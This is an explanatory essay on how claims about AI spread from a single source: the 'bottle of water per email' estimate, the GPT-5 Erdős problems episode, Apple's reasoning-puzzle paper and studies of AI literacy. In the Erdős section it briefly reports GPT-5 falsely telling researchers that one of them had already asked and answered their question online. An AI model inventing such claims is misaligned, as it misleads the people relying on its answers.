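Energy and data centres came last among the complaints in the videos that Hall and his colleagues sorted. Yet the claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email is very well known. Nobody can check this by using ChatGPT, so almost everyone who repeats or disputes it relies on secondhand information. The claim's history is unusually clear, because nearly every version goes back to Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside.

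### What the original paper found

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many remove it by evaporating water in cooling towers. Many power stations evaporate water too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a paper that Ren co-wrote, estimated both amounts for GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT. They used this formula:

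water per reply = energy per reply × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-plant water per kWh)

The overhead is a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. For Microsoft's average American data centre, cooling took 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the overhead was 1.17, and generating the electricity took 3.142 litres per kWh. Li and colleagues assumed that a reply of 150 to 300 words needed 0.004 kWh, or 4 watt-hours (Wh):

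0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) ≈ 0.0169 litres

Each reply uses about 17 ml of water, so a half-litre bottle is enough for about 30 replies. Only 2.2 ml of that evaporates at the data centre, and the other 14.7 ml at power plants.

The number of replies per bottle depends heavily on location. It is about 10 in Washington State and 70 in Ireland, which Li and colleagues summarised as "roughly 10-50". Washington's number is low because the state gets most of its electricity from dams, and the method counts water that evaporates from the reservoirs behind them. The range was 20 to 50 when the paper first came out, according to the university's announcement, *AI programs consume large volumes of scarce water* (Danelski, 2023).

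The 4 Wh figure was a rough assumption. OpenAI had estimated that GPT-3 used 0.4 kWh to write 100 pages, and Li and colleagues treated one reply as one page. They thought the true figure could be several times higher, because a model of similar size had used about 16 Wh per reply in tests.

### From 4 to 140 watt-hours

In September 2024, Verma and Tan, in *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, an article for *The Washington Post*, reported a much larger figure that Ren had calculated for GPT-4, a newer model. A 100-word email took 519 ml of water and 140 Wh of electricity, according to a summary of the article, illuminem's *A bottle of water per email*. Ren seems to have kept the same rates for water and put in 35 times as much energy:

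0.14 × (0.55 + 3.142) ≈ 0.517 litres

This calculation leaves out the overhead. Including it would give 592 ml, so the 140 Wh probably covered the whole building already. Verma and Tan referred readers to the GPT-3 paper for the method, but that paper has no energy figure for GPT-4.

In *I might have found the specific way*, Andy Masley, a writer who thinks people worry too much about AI's water use, tried to work out where the 140 Wh came from. Masley started from a podcast in which Ren said that writing two emails with GPT-4 took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. A Model 3 uses about 273 Wh per mile, which works out to about 137 Wh per email. Ren also said he had extrapolated from smaller models, using a rumour that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

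Masley inferred the rest from a separate estimate by Ren's team that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, used 17 Wh to write 500 words, or 5.1 Wh for a 150-word email. GPT-4 was supposedly about 26 times as large, and multiplying 5.1 Wh by 26 gives 133 Wh. The match is close enough to be persuasive, but Masley's reconstruction is unconfirmed because Ren has not published his calculation.

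If it is right, Ren's method had a serious flaw. According to the same reports that gave GPT-4 1.8 trillion parameters, it used only about 280 billion of them at a time. On that basis, it would have needed about four times as much energy as the smaller model, or around 20 Wh. Masley added further corrections. The largest came from Microsoft researchers, who found that laboratory measurements of this kind could overstate real energy use by 4 to 20 times. He concluded that the Post's figure was 50 to 250 times too high.

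The upper end of that range is doubtful, because Masley multiplied several errors together while conceding that they were not fully independent. A simpler check is more convincing. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so an email that used 140 Wh would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, whereas in practice each server answered many people at once.

In Knowable Magazine's *How much of a problem is AI's water use*, Ren called the estimate outdated because models have become more efficient, but he does not describe it as a mistake. He also told Masley in May 2026 that people should not apply it to ChatGPT in general or to current systems. Both men reject the figure for today's chatbots, though the server check suggests it was probably too high in 2024 as well.

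### How an email became every prompt

Before the Post's article, journalists were already choosing the most striking part of the range. Two articles accurately reported an extreme case. Neowin's *ChatGPT 'drinks' half a litre of water for every 20 prompts* (2023) gave only the worse figure in its headline, although its text gave a range of 20 to 50. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech firms conceal water and power demands of AI computing* (2024) reported a bottle used for "as few as 10 queries".

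The Post's figure spread within days. Futurism, TechRepublic's *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* and Fortune's *How much water does AI use* all repeated it that September. Tom's Hardware reported "up to 3 bottles", roughly what the formula gives for 140 Wh in Washington State. Masley's list of later repetitions includes *Newsweek* and the fact-checking site Snopes.

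Accounts of the claim soon left out the water used at power plants. Verma and Tan's text explains the water only as a way of cooling servers. Masley says the article did make clear that much of the water was used elsewhere, but that many people saw only its opening graphic. Fresh Water News' *A bottle of water per email*, a short notice for readers in Colorado, presents the bottle as something a "study found" and mentions no use of water except cooling. By the paper's rates, about 85% of the half litre would have evaporated at power plants, possibly in another county, though someone reading the notice will naturally picture it all evaporating from a data centre.

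People also extended the claim from emails to any use of a chatbot. Masley describes a hugely popular TikTok video that ends by telling viewers that every prompt uses a whole bottle. Indiana University's leaflet *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence* gives the same figure for "a single conversation". That version may come from a more credible source, Ren. In April 2023, he told The Markup, for *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, that a short conversation used a bottle, but he meant one with 20 to 50 questions and answers. Without that detail, a reader could take "conversation" to mean a single question.

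Some writers misreported the number even though they cited a paper that gave it correctly. In June 2026, Fadilpasic (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* that one GPT-3 query needed a whole 500 ml bottle. The article linked to the version of the GPT-3 study that Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had published in a computing magazine, which still gives 10 to 50 replies per bottle. Fadilpasic's figure is about 30 times the paper's American average.

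Five days later, Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026) also repeated the claim that an email uses a bottle of water, three weeks after Ren had rejected that figure for current systems. Space Daily was otherwise more careful, including the water used by power plants and calling the figure an estimate. A correction in emails or on a blog reaches far fewer people than the original headline, and a conscientious writer could easily have missed this one.

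The problem also appears in academic writing. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, including water that power plants take from a river and put back. The bottle estimate counts only water that evaporates, which they projected at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on reducing AI's water use, gives the larger range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally reserve for the smaller one. It also replaces their reference to GPT-3 replies with "AI responses", although models have changed since GPT-3's release in 2020.

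When people discuss the number on forums, they may argue mainly about whom to believe. In one thread, a commenter rejected an estimate of 2 ml because it relied on figures from Google and Altman, and insisted on 0.5 to 1.5 litres, about the range in the Post's article. The suspicion was reasonable, since Google and OpenAI both have a financial interest in a low number. But the commenter treated that interest as proof of a much higher number, which its source had by then withdrawn for current chatbots.

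It is hard to tell how many people believe that a ChatGPT email uses a bottle of water. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley says that people worry most about water, but this is his impression from conversations and social media. A useful survey would ask people how much water they think an email uses and where they think the water goes.

### Many reports, one source

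Someone who looked the claim up in 2025 would have found that a newspaper, a business magazine, several technology sites and a fact-checker all agreed. They all relied on Ren's estimate, so treating them as separate evidence would be correlation neglect.

If a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a source of this kind is right 70% of the time, one report should make the reader 70% confident. Each of four independent reports multiplies the odds by 7/3, bringing them to about 30 to one, or 97% confidence. But if three of the four articles merely copied the first, the reader should still be 70% confident.

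Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested whether people make this distinction in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). They gave people several short articles that mostly agreed on a conclusion. For some, the agreeing articles drew on different primary sources, and for others they all drew on the same one. Readers were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even when they had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

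Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) suspected that readers in the earlier experiments had not been sure whether the different sources were independent. When they made the independence obvious, people paid more attention to the difference between independent sources and repeats of a single source. News stories rarely make this obvious. A reader may have to follow two or three links to find out that the stories all lead back to the same researcher.

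In a few lines, Windows Central's *A new study reveals OpenAI's dated GPT-3 uses more water* cites a finding of one bottle per query, a "recent study" of three bottles per 100 words, a Riverside study of two litres per 50 replies, and a new study with a still higher figure. At least three of the four appear to come from Ren's group, and the newest is another version of *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, but readers would reasonably think that scientists kept discovering the problem was worse.

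A reader of Masley's blog imagined an extreme case in which a video maker misreads a preprint, a larger channel picks up the story, the BBC cites the channel, and *The New York Times* cites the BBC. The video maker then tells doubters to believe the BBC and the *Times*, and the published version of the preprint quotes the *Times* in a footnote. The spread of the water claim differs from an information cascade, in which people ignore their own evidence and follow others, because hardly any of the people repeating the claim had evidence of their own.

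### What the later figures count

AI companies began to publish their own figures in 2025. Most are far below a bottle, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | Water per reply | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 | 17 ml | Cooling (2.2 ml) and power plants (14.7 ml) |
| Ren for Verma and Tan, GPT-4, 2024 | 519 ml | Cooling and power plants, for a 100-word email |
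| Sam Altman, ChatGPT, 2025 | 0.32 ml | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini, 2025 | 0.26 ml | Cooling only, for the median text prompt |
| Mistral AI, 2025 | 45 ml | A broader life-cycle estimate, for about a page of text |
| Ren, average chatbot, 2026 | About 15 ml | Cooling (about 5 ml) and power plants |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that an average query uses one fifteenth of a teaspoon of water (about 0.3 ml). WIRED (2025) noted that he did not define an average query or say whether the figure included training the model. He probably left out the water evaporated at power plants. The same post said an average query uses 0.34 Wh of energy, and generating that much electricity evaporates about 1.1 ml of water at the US average rate, more than three times his total.

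*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out that Google also left out the water used by power plants. Ren told The Verge in August 2025 that this hid critical information, and Mukherjee (2026) repeated the objection in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. Google estimated that the same prompt used 0.24 Wh of electricity, so the power plants would add about 0.75 ml of water and bring the total to roughly 1 ml. That is about four times Google's figure, but it would still take about 500 such prompts to use a bottle of water.

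Ren's current figure is about 15 times larger than that. The two may cover different models and lengths of reply, and outsiders cannot check Google's data. In a November 2025 talk, Ren said that such numbers "can be correct within their own context" and that comparing them directly can mislead people, according to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*. Masley, who is arguing for one side, made Ren's figure of 15 ml public, but agreeing on it goes against neither man's interest. The figure is also close to the 17 ml in the GPT-3 paper, so anyone who had ignored the Post's article and kept quoting the original study would have been about right.

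The number of messages sent to ChatGPT is another reason to reject the old figure. According to UC Riverside, people were sending more than 2.5 billion a day by July 2025. At 140 Wh each, those messages would have used about 128 terawatt-hours a year. Li and colleagues cite a forecast of 85 to 134 terawatt-hours for all AI worldwide in 2027. An ordinary ChatGPT message could not have used 140 Wh in 2025, though this doesn't rule out the estimate for GPT-4 in 2024.

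Even the wrong number is small compared with an individual's total water use. Willison's *The AI water issue is fake* quotes Masley's estimate that the average American's way of life consumes 422 gallons (about 1,600 litres) of water a day. Raising that by 1% would take about 1,070 replies a day at 15 ml each, or 31 emails a day at the Post's 519 ml.

### Is the water issue fake?

Willison's title comes from Masley's *The AI water issue is fake*, the most popular reply to the bottle claim. The article is milder than its title. Masley grants that a single data centre can strain a local water system, as a factory can, but argues that using a chatbot adds almost nothing to the problem. People repeat a title more readily than a qualification, though, as they did with the bottle claim. *The Myth of Water Usage in Datacenters*, by jeibros, lists Masley's blog first among its references and calls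 AI's water use "a problem that barely exists".

The industry has also made careless claims. WIRED quotes an article that the leaders of an AI lobby group wrote for Fox News, which called data centres' water use "minimal and often recycled" and less than that of golf courses. The golf comparison is true of national totals, but one of them was campaigning at the time for a data centre in Arizona, where the local water supply matters more. Masley denies that the industry pays him.

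According to WIRED, one burger takes more than 400 gallons of water, about as much as 100,000 chatbot replies at Ren's estimate of 15 ml per reply. However, Li and colleagues point out that farming mostly uses rainwater held in the soil, while data centres and power plants mostly draw on rivers, lakes and groundwater that people could otherwise use. A burger may still need far more water from those sources than an email does, but the ratio would be smaller.

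Masley is right that the amounts are small nationally. He estimates that American data centres consumed about 0.2% of the country's freshwater in 2023. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), which presents the problem as much more serious, puts their direct use at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and adds 211 billion for electricity. The total is about 0.5% of national consumption as Masley measures it. Part of the difference may be reservoir evaporation, which he thinks should not count because the dams would be there anyway.

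Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, would go further and leave power plants' water use out of the total, since people rarely count it for other industries. Ren would include it because a data centre causes that demand for electricity. A single total is not much use to a town deciding whether to allow a data centre, whichever rule is used. Harvard researchers treat cooling and electricity as separate problems, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). A company can cool its servers without evaporating water on site, but this usually takes more electricity, and the power plants may then use more water elsewhere.

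The strongest reason not to call the issue fake is that data centres can strain local water supplies. The Water Foundation found that two-thirds of data centre construction since 2022 had been in areas already short of water. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that AI's water use was not a nationwide crisis but would be a big problem in places like these. Koomey agreed that nobody could dismiss the problem in advance, because each project's effect on water depends on its design and location.

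In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Masley noticed that a confusion over units had made the figure about a thousand times too high, and Hao publicly thanked him and set about correcting it. By the corrected figure, the data centre could still have needed about as much water as the local population, during a drought that had lasted more than a decade.

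People often cannot get the local figures that would settle such arguments. Officials in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, spent months in court trying to keep Google's water use from *The Oregonian*, arguing that it was a trade secret. When the newspaper won, the records showed that Google's data centres were using nearly a quarter of the city's water.

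## Two overread claims about what AI can do

Claims about AI's abilities can lose their qualifications as people repeat them, much as the estimate for the water in an email did. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten unsolved mathematics problems, and enthusiasts spread the claim. The model had only found solutions that mathematicians had published years before. Four months earlier, researchers at Apple had shown that several AI models failed at long puzzles. Sceptics spread the claim, made in a post with 12 million views, that this proved such models "don't actually reason at all".

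### Ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed many problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these problems on a website and marks each one open or solved. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open, according to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports from OpenAI.

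Sawhney and Sellke explain that, in practice, "open" meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Someone could already have solved the problem. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on one of these problems and praised it to other students. He eventually found that someone had solved it decades earlier, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

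GPT-5's first success was problem 339. Every positive whole number is the sum of at most four squares, and the problem covers every set of numbers that works the way the squares do. For the squares, the question is whether the sums of exactly four different squares still make up a sizeable share of all whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the problem in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, so a person looking for the answer might have had to check hundreds of them. GPT-5 Pro found the answer on its first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page.

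Sawhney and Sellke then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked open on the site, and found published solutions to ten. One was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated for them. In another case, GPT-5 added an easy step of its own to connect an old result to Erdős's question.

They saw no invented references. But when two other researchers in the same collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory, its response included the false claim that one of them had already asked the question on a website and received an answer there.

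### How "listed as open" became "previously unsolved"

The first post about this work was accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the sequence. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and joked that it had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had done so 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, changed this to ten "previously unsolved" problems. This changed the meaning, because a problem listed as open may already have a published solution.

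Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* traces the false claim to a post that Weil had misunderstood. If so, Weil was relying on secondhand information too, even though Sellke, his colleague at OpenAI, was one of the two mathematicians who had done the work.

Bloom replied that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post. Bubeck deleted one of his own, which about 100,000 people had seen, according to Marcus, in *Erdosgate*. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models.)

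Bubeck said people had misunderstood him. His first post supports this, but it also shows that he knew the difference between finding a solution and solving a problem. The Decoder, a technology site, made the same point about his later phrase "found solutions", which could mean either.

This correction spread much faster than any correction of the water estimate, and some people then read too much into it. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She also wrote that GPT-5 had passed off other people's answers as its own, although it had cited their papers. Even The Decoder misquoted Bloom, changing "misrepresentation" to "misinterpretation", which sounds more like an honest mistake.

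### Apple's four puzzles

The Apple researchers studied "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave them four puzzles that the researchers could make harder by adding pieces:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
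- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each size. A program checked every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

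Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which take at least 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to nearly zero. They wrote out less of their reasoning as they approached that point, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure made little difference. They mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

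The title "The Illusion of Thinking" is much bolder than the paper's conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers", but they acknowledged that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

Ruben Hassid wrote the post with 12 million views, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. Hassid wrote that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models do not reason and merely memorise patterns. A user called AbuTahir put the same two sentences at the top of a thread on Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit. The thread got 878 up-votes and 43 down-votes. Anyone who felt surer of the claim after seeing both posts was showing correlation neglect.

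Other accounts were milder, some only slightly. MacRumors wrote in *Apple research questions AI reasoning models just days before WWDC* (2025) that the models relied on pattern matching instead of "genuine reasoning". Marcus wrote in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* that the paper had all but destroyed the idea that the models could reason "reliably". The word "reliably" makes his claim much easier to defend than Hassid's. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the paper looked like a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to expose the models' failings.

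### Output limits and impossible crossings

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen supplied the idea and ran the tests, and Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of it. One objection was that the longest answers could not have fit in the space the models had. Models produce text in short pieces called tokens. Each move takes about ten tokens, and the Apple researchers generally allowed 64,000.

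| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

At that limit, no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks, however good it was at the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list is short, and Lawsen conceded in a corrected version that the models' accuracy collapsed well before they reached the limit.

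Small errors also add up over a long answer. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time (0.99³¹), the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. But it doesn't fully explain Apple's results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that made mistakes that often would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever failed it.

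Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, offered a more mundane explanation in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. He repeated part of the experiment and found that, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long, gave the correct procedure, and then filled in a wrong answer without working it out. This may well be why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Chan added that he would almost certainly make mistakes himself if he had to write out 1,023 moves, and would write a program instead.

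Lawsen had asked several models to write such a program for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the solution is so well known that models have probably seen it in training, so being able to program it shows little about reasoning. That is fair, but following a known procedure for 255 moves mostly tests accuracy rather than reasoning. The sceptic Colin Fraser, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought failing that test was enough to count against the models, because they had the instructions and could not do the steps. His point is a good reason not to trust those models with a long procedure unsupervised, but it is weak evidence that they could not reason about anything.

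The objection to River Crossing was simpler. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. They later removed these cases, explaining that larger puzzles need a bigger boat, which changes the problem. They admitted the error only indirectly. But they were right that it did not affect their result for three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution.

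*Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen explaining that he had intended his reply as "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, mocked the enthusiasts who were still sharing it as a serious refutation. They deserved some of the mockery, since the reply contained mathematical errors. But Kellogg pointed out that it also contained valid criticisms, and the river-crossing puzzle with six pairs was unsolvable even if the reply was satire.

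### What AI systems did next

Marcus ended the same post, from June 2025, by quoting a software engineer's remark that language models "are decent solvers of already solved problems". The Erdős episode in October seemed to confirm this almost literally.

It was out of date within months. In November 2025, Sawhney and Sellke reported that GPT-5 had contributed a new idea to problem 848, which they then settled with the help of earlier suggestions from three people on Bloom's site. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. OpenAI published the result with supporting remarks from several mathematicians, one of whom was Bloom, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

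In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems. The solutions settled three of Erdős's problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000. It had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, and Willison (2026) observed that it had not disclosed how many.

Bloom then helped design a test that a model could not pass by looking up old papers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems from the 652 still open. Models had no internet access and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath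 Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The other 51 were still open, so the successes do not show that AI can solve every problem it is given.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

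Weil's post was still false, because GPT-5 had not solved those ten problems. People who believed it were wrong about that model, even though later models happened to do something similar to what they had imagined. Bloom's correction was sound, but it covered only ten problems and one model. Anyone who took it to mean that AI would never solve an open problem was proved wrong within about seven months.

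The later proofs refute the claim that AI cannot reason, at least if "reason" means working out something that nobody has worked out before. People can define the word more narrowly, but then the claim no longer predicts what AI will be unable to do. The proofs do not overturn Apple's measurements, which covered models from early 2025 working without tools such as a program that checks each step. A 2026 model might still make a mistake if it had to write out thousands of moves without tools.

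Researchers have made this mistake before. Chan recounts that in the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with a single layer cannot compute a simple function called "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers can compute it easily, but Minsky and Papert's book helped bring on a long slump in AI research.

### What a reader without mathematics could have checked

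Marcus suspected that people believed the GPT-5 claim because they wanted to, and Chan suspected that people promoted the Apple paper because it "fit their narrative". Neither measured why people shared the posts, but readers on either side could have checked a few things without knowing any mathematics.

Readers could check the Erdős claim by finding the earlier posts. Bubeck had written about "literature search" and Sellke about problems "listed as open", and neither phrase means that GPT-5 had proved anything new. A reader who saw only Weil's post could still have asked where the proofs were, since someone who solves ten famous problems can normally show the proofs.

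Bloom's reply was better evidence than the others because he ran the website and had decided which problems to mark as open. Hassabis is a more famous scientist, but he works for a competitor, and he added no information by calling the episode embarrassing. Bloom's site now carries a warning that a problem's open status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website". He later endorsed OpenAI's result in May 2026, so a reader who followed him would have been right both times.

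The Apple paper had no equivalent of Bloom, because informed people disagreed about what the results meant. A non-expert can still look at what each side conceded. Lawsen conceded that the models failed before they ran out of space, and Shojaee and colleagues withdrew the largest river-crossing puzzles. Chan accepted that language models might be unable to carry out thousands of steps by hand, but denied that this would show they cannot reason. These concessions are more reliable than either side's main claim, because nobody gains by making them.

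The paper's summary alone also gave reason to doubt Hassid's version. It reports that models that wrote out their working did better on puzzles of medium difficulty than models that did not, which is hard to explain if the working is worthless. Hassid wrote that the models had an "unlimited budget", but the paper gives a limit of 64,000 tokens. He also wrote that the models had never seen the puzzles before, though one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, is a well-known children's toy.

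Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes the same checks. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it and listed the reasons. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people had run the code themselves. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors, and links to the scripts so that anyone can repeat it.

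## Do people who know less about AI oppose it more?

Enthusiasts often say that people oppose AI because they don't understand it, and critics say that only people who don't understand it are impressed by it. Researchers have tested both claims by quizzing people about AI and asking what they think of it. The results depend on whether the researchers ask people if they fear AI, approve of it or would use it.

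### Opponents of genetically modified food

The best-known evidence that opponents of a technology know less about it is about genetically modified (GM) food, not AI. In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues published *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*. They asked 501 American adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their concern about it, each from 1 to 7, and averaged the two ratings.

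Participants also rated their own understanding of GM food. To test their actual knowledge, the researchers gave them 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". Answers ranged from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and each earned between −3 and 3 points. Someone who got ten statements right and five wrong, all with full confidence, would score 15, but would score 30 if they had been unsure about those five. A low score could therefore come from misplaced confidence as well as ignorance, but the results were similar when the researchers simply counted right answers.

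For each extra point of opposition, test scores, which could range from −45 to 45, fell by 1.35 points and self-rated understanding rose by 0.26. The strongest opponents therefore scored about eight points lower than people with no objection and rated their understanding about a point and a half higher. The paper's title makes the difference sound larger than it was. Opposition accounted for only about 4% of the variation in test scores, so many strong opponents must have known more than many supporters.

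In a follow-up in the United States, France and Germany, strong opponents again rated their understanding higher. Their test scores were lower, but the difference was statistically clear only in the United States. A separate American study found the same pattern for gene therapy as for GM food.

This is hard to apply directly to AI. Most scientists consider GM food safe to eat. In another of the studies, 73% of people with any objection gave safety or health as their main reason, so most objectors disagreed with the scientific evidence. There is no similar agreement about the safety of AI. Some of AI's strongest critics are experts, and a quiz cannot show that they are wrong.

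### People who find AI magical

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel first asked 432 people to guess how knowledge of AI relates to wanting to use it. About two-thirds expected people who knew more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would market AI products to customers who knew more about AI.

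Most of the results showed the opposite. The researchers wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test on where companies use AI, how it works and what rules apply to it. They also had Claude and ChatGPT write a 17-question test from a published list of things a person should know about AI. In each study below, people with lower scores were keener on AI. The last column is calculated from the published statistics.

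| Participants | Test | What the researchers asked about | Variation that test scores account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | 25 questions | Letting a chatbot help with written assignments | 5% |
| 401 online workers | 17 questions | Use of AI tools in the past six months | 8% |
| 1,006 adults matched to the US population | 25 questions | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | 10% |
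| 1,000 online participants | 17 questions | General openness to AI products | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 questions | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | 4% |

In the sample matched to the US population, people who got ten more questions right were about one point less keen on AI on a seven-point scale. But the link almost disappeared when the researchers asked about AI products in general, the question closest to those in opinion polls.

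Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical. If a program can predict which jokes people will laugh at, someone who doesn't know how it works may assume it has a sense of humour and be amazed, while someone who knows that it matches patterns in old data is less impressed. People with lower test scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and people who agreed with these were keener on AI. But in the sample matched to the US population, seeing AI as magical accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between scores and keenness, so most of the link must have another cause.

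The strongest support for their explanation comes from a final study of 1,006 people. The researchers randomly gave some of them tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as humour or emotion, and others tasks that do not, such as calculation. People with lower scores were keener on AI than people with higher scores for the first kind of task, but the pattern reversed for the second.

Careless answers could also produce some of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random gets few test questions right and would average 3 on the five-point scale of past AI use, compared with about 1.8 for all participants. That person would seem to know little about AI and be keen on it. Tully and colleagues screened participants with attention checks, but these don't catch everyone. In the undergraduate study, 42% failed the check and the researchers kept them in the main analysis, although excluding them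 did not change the conclusion.

People can be willing to use AI without approving of it. Someone might worry that AI will make people obsolete and still ask a chatbot to write a wedding speech. In the study of general openness, people who scored lower on knowledge of AI were somewhat more afraid of its effect on humanity and thought it less capable, but they were still slightly more open to AI products.

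### Dutch sceptics who knew as much as average

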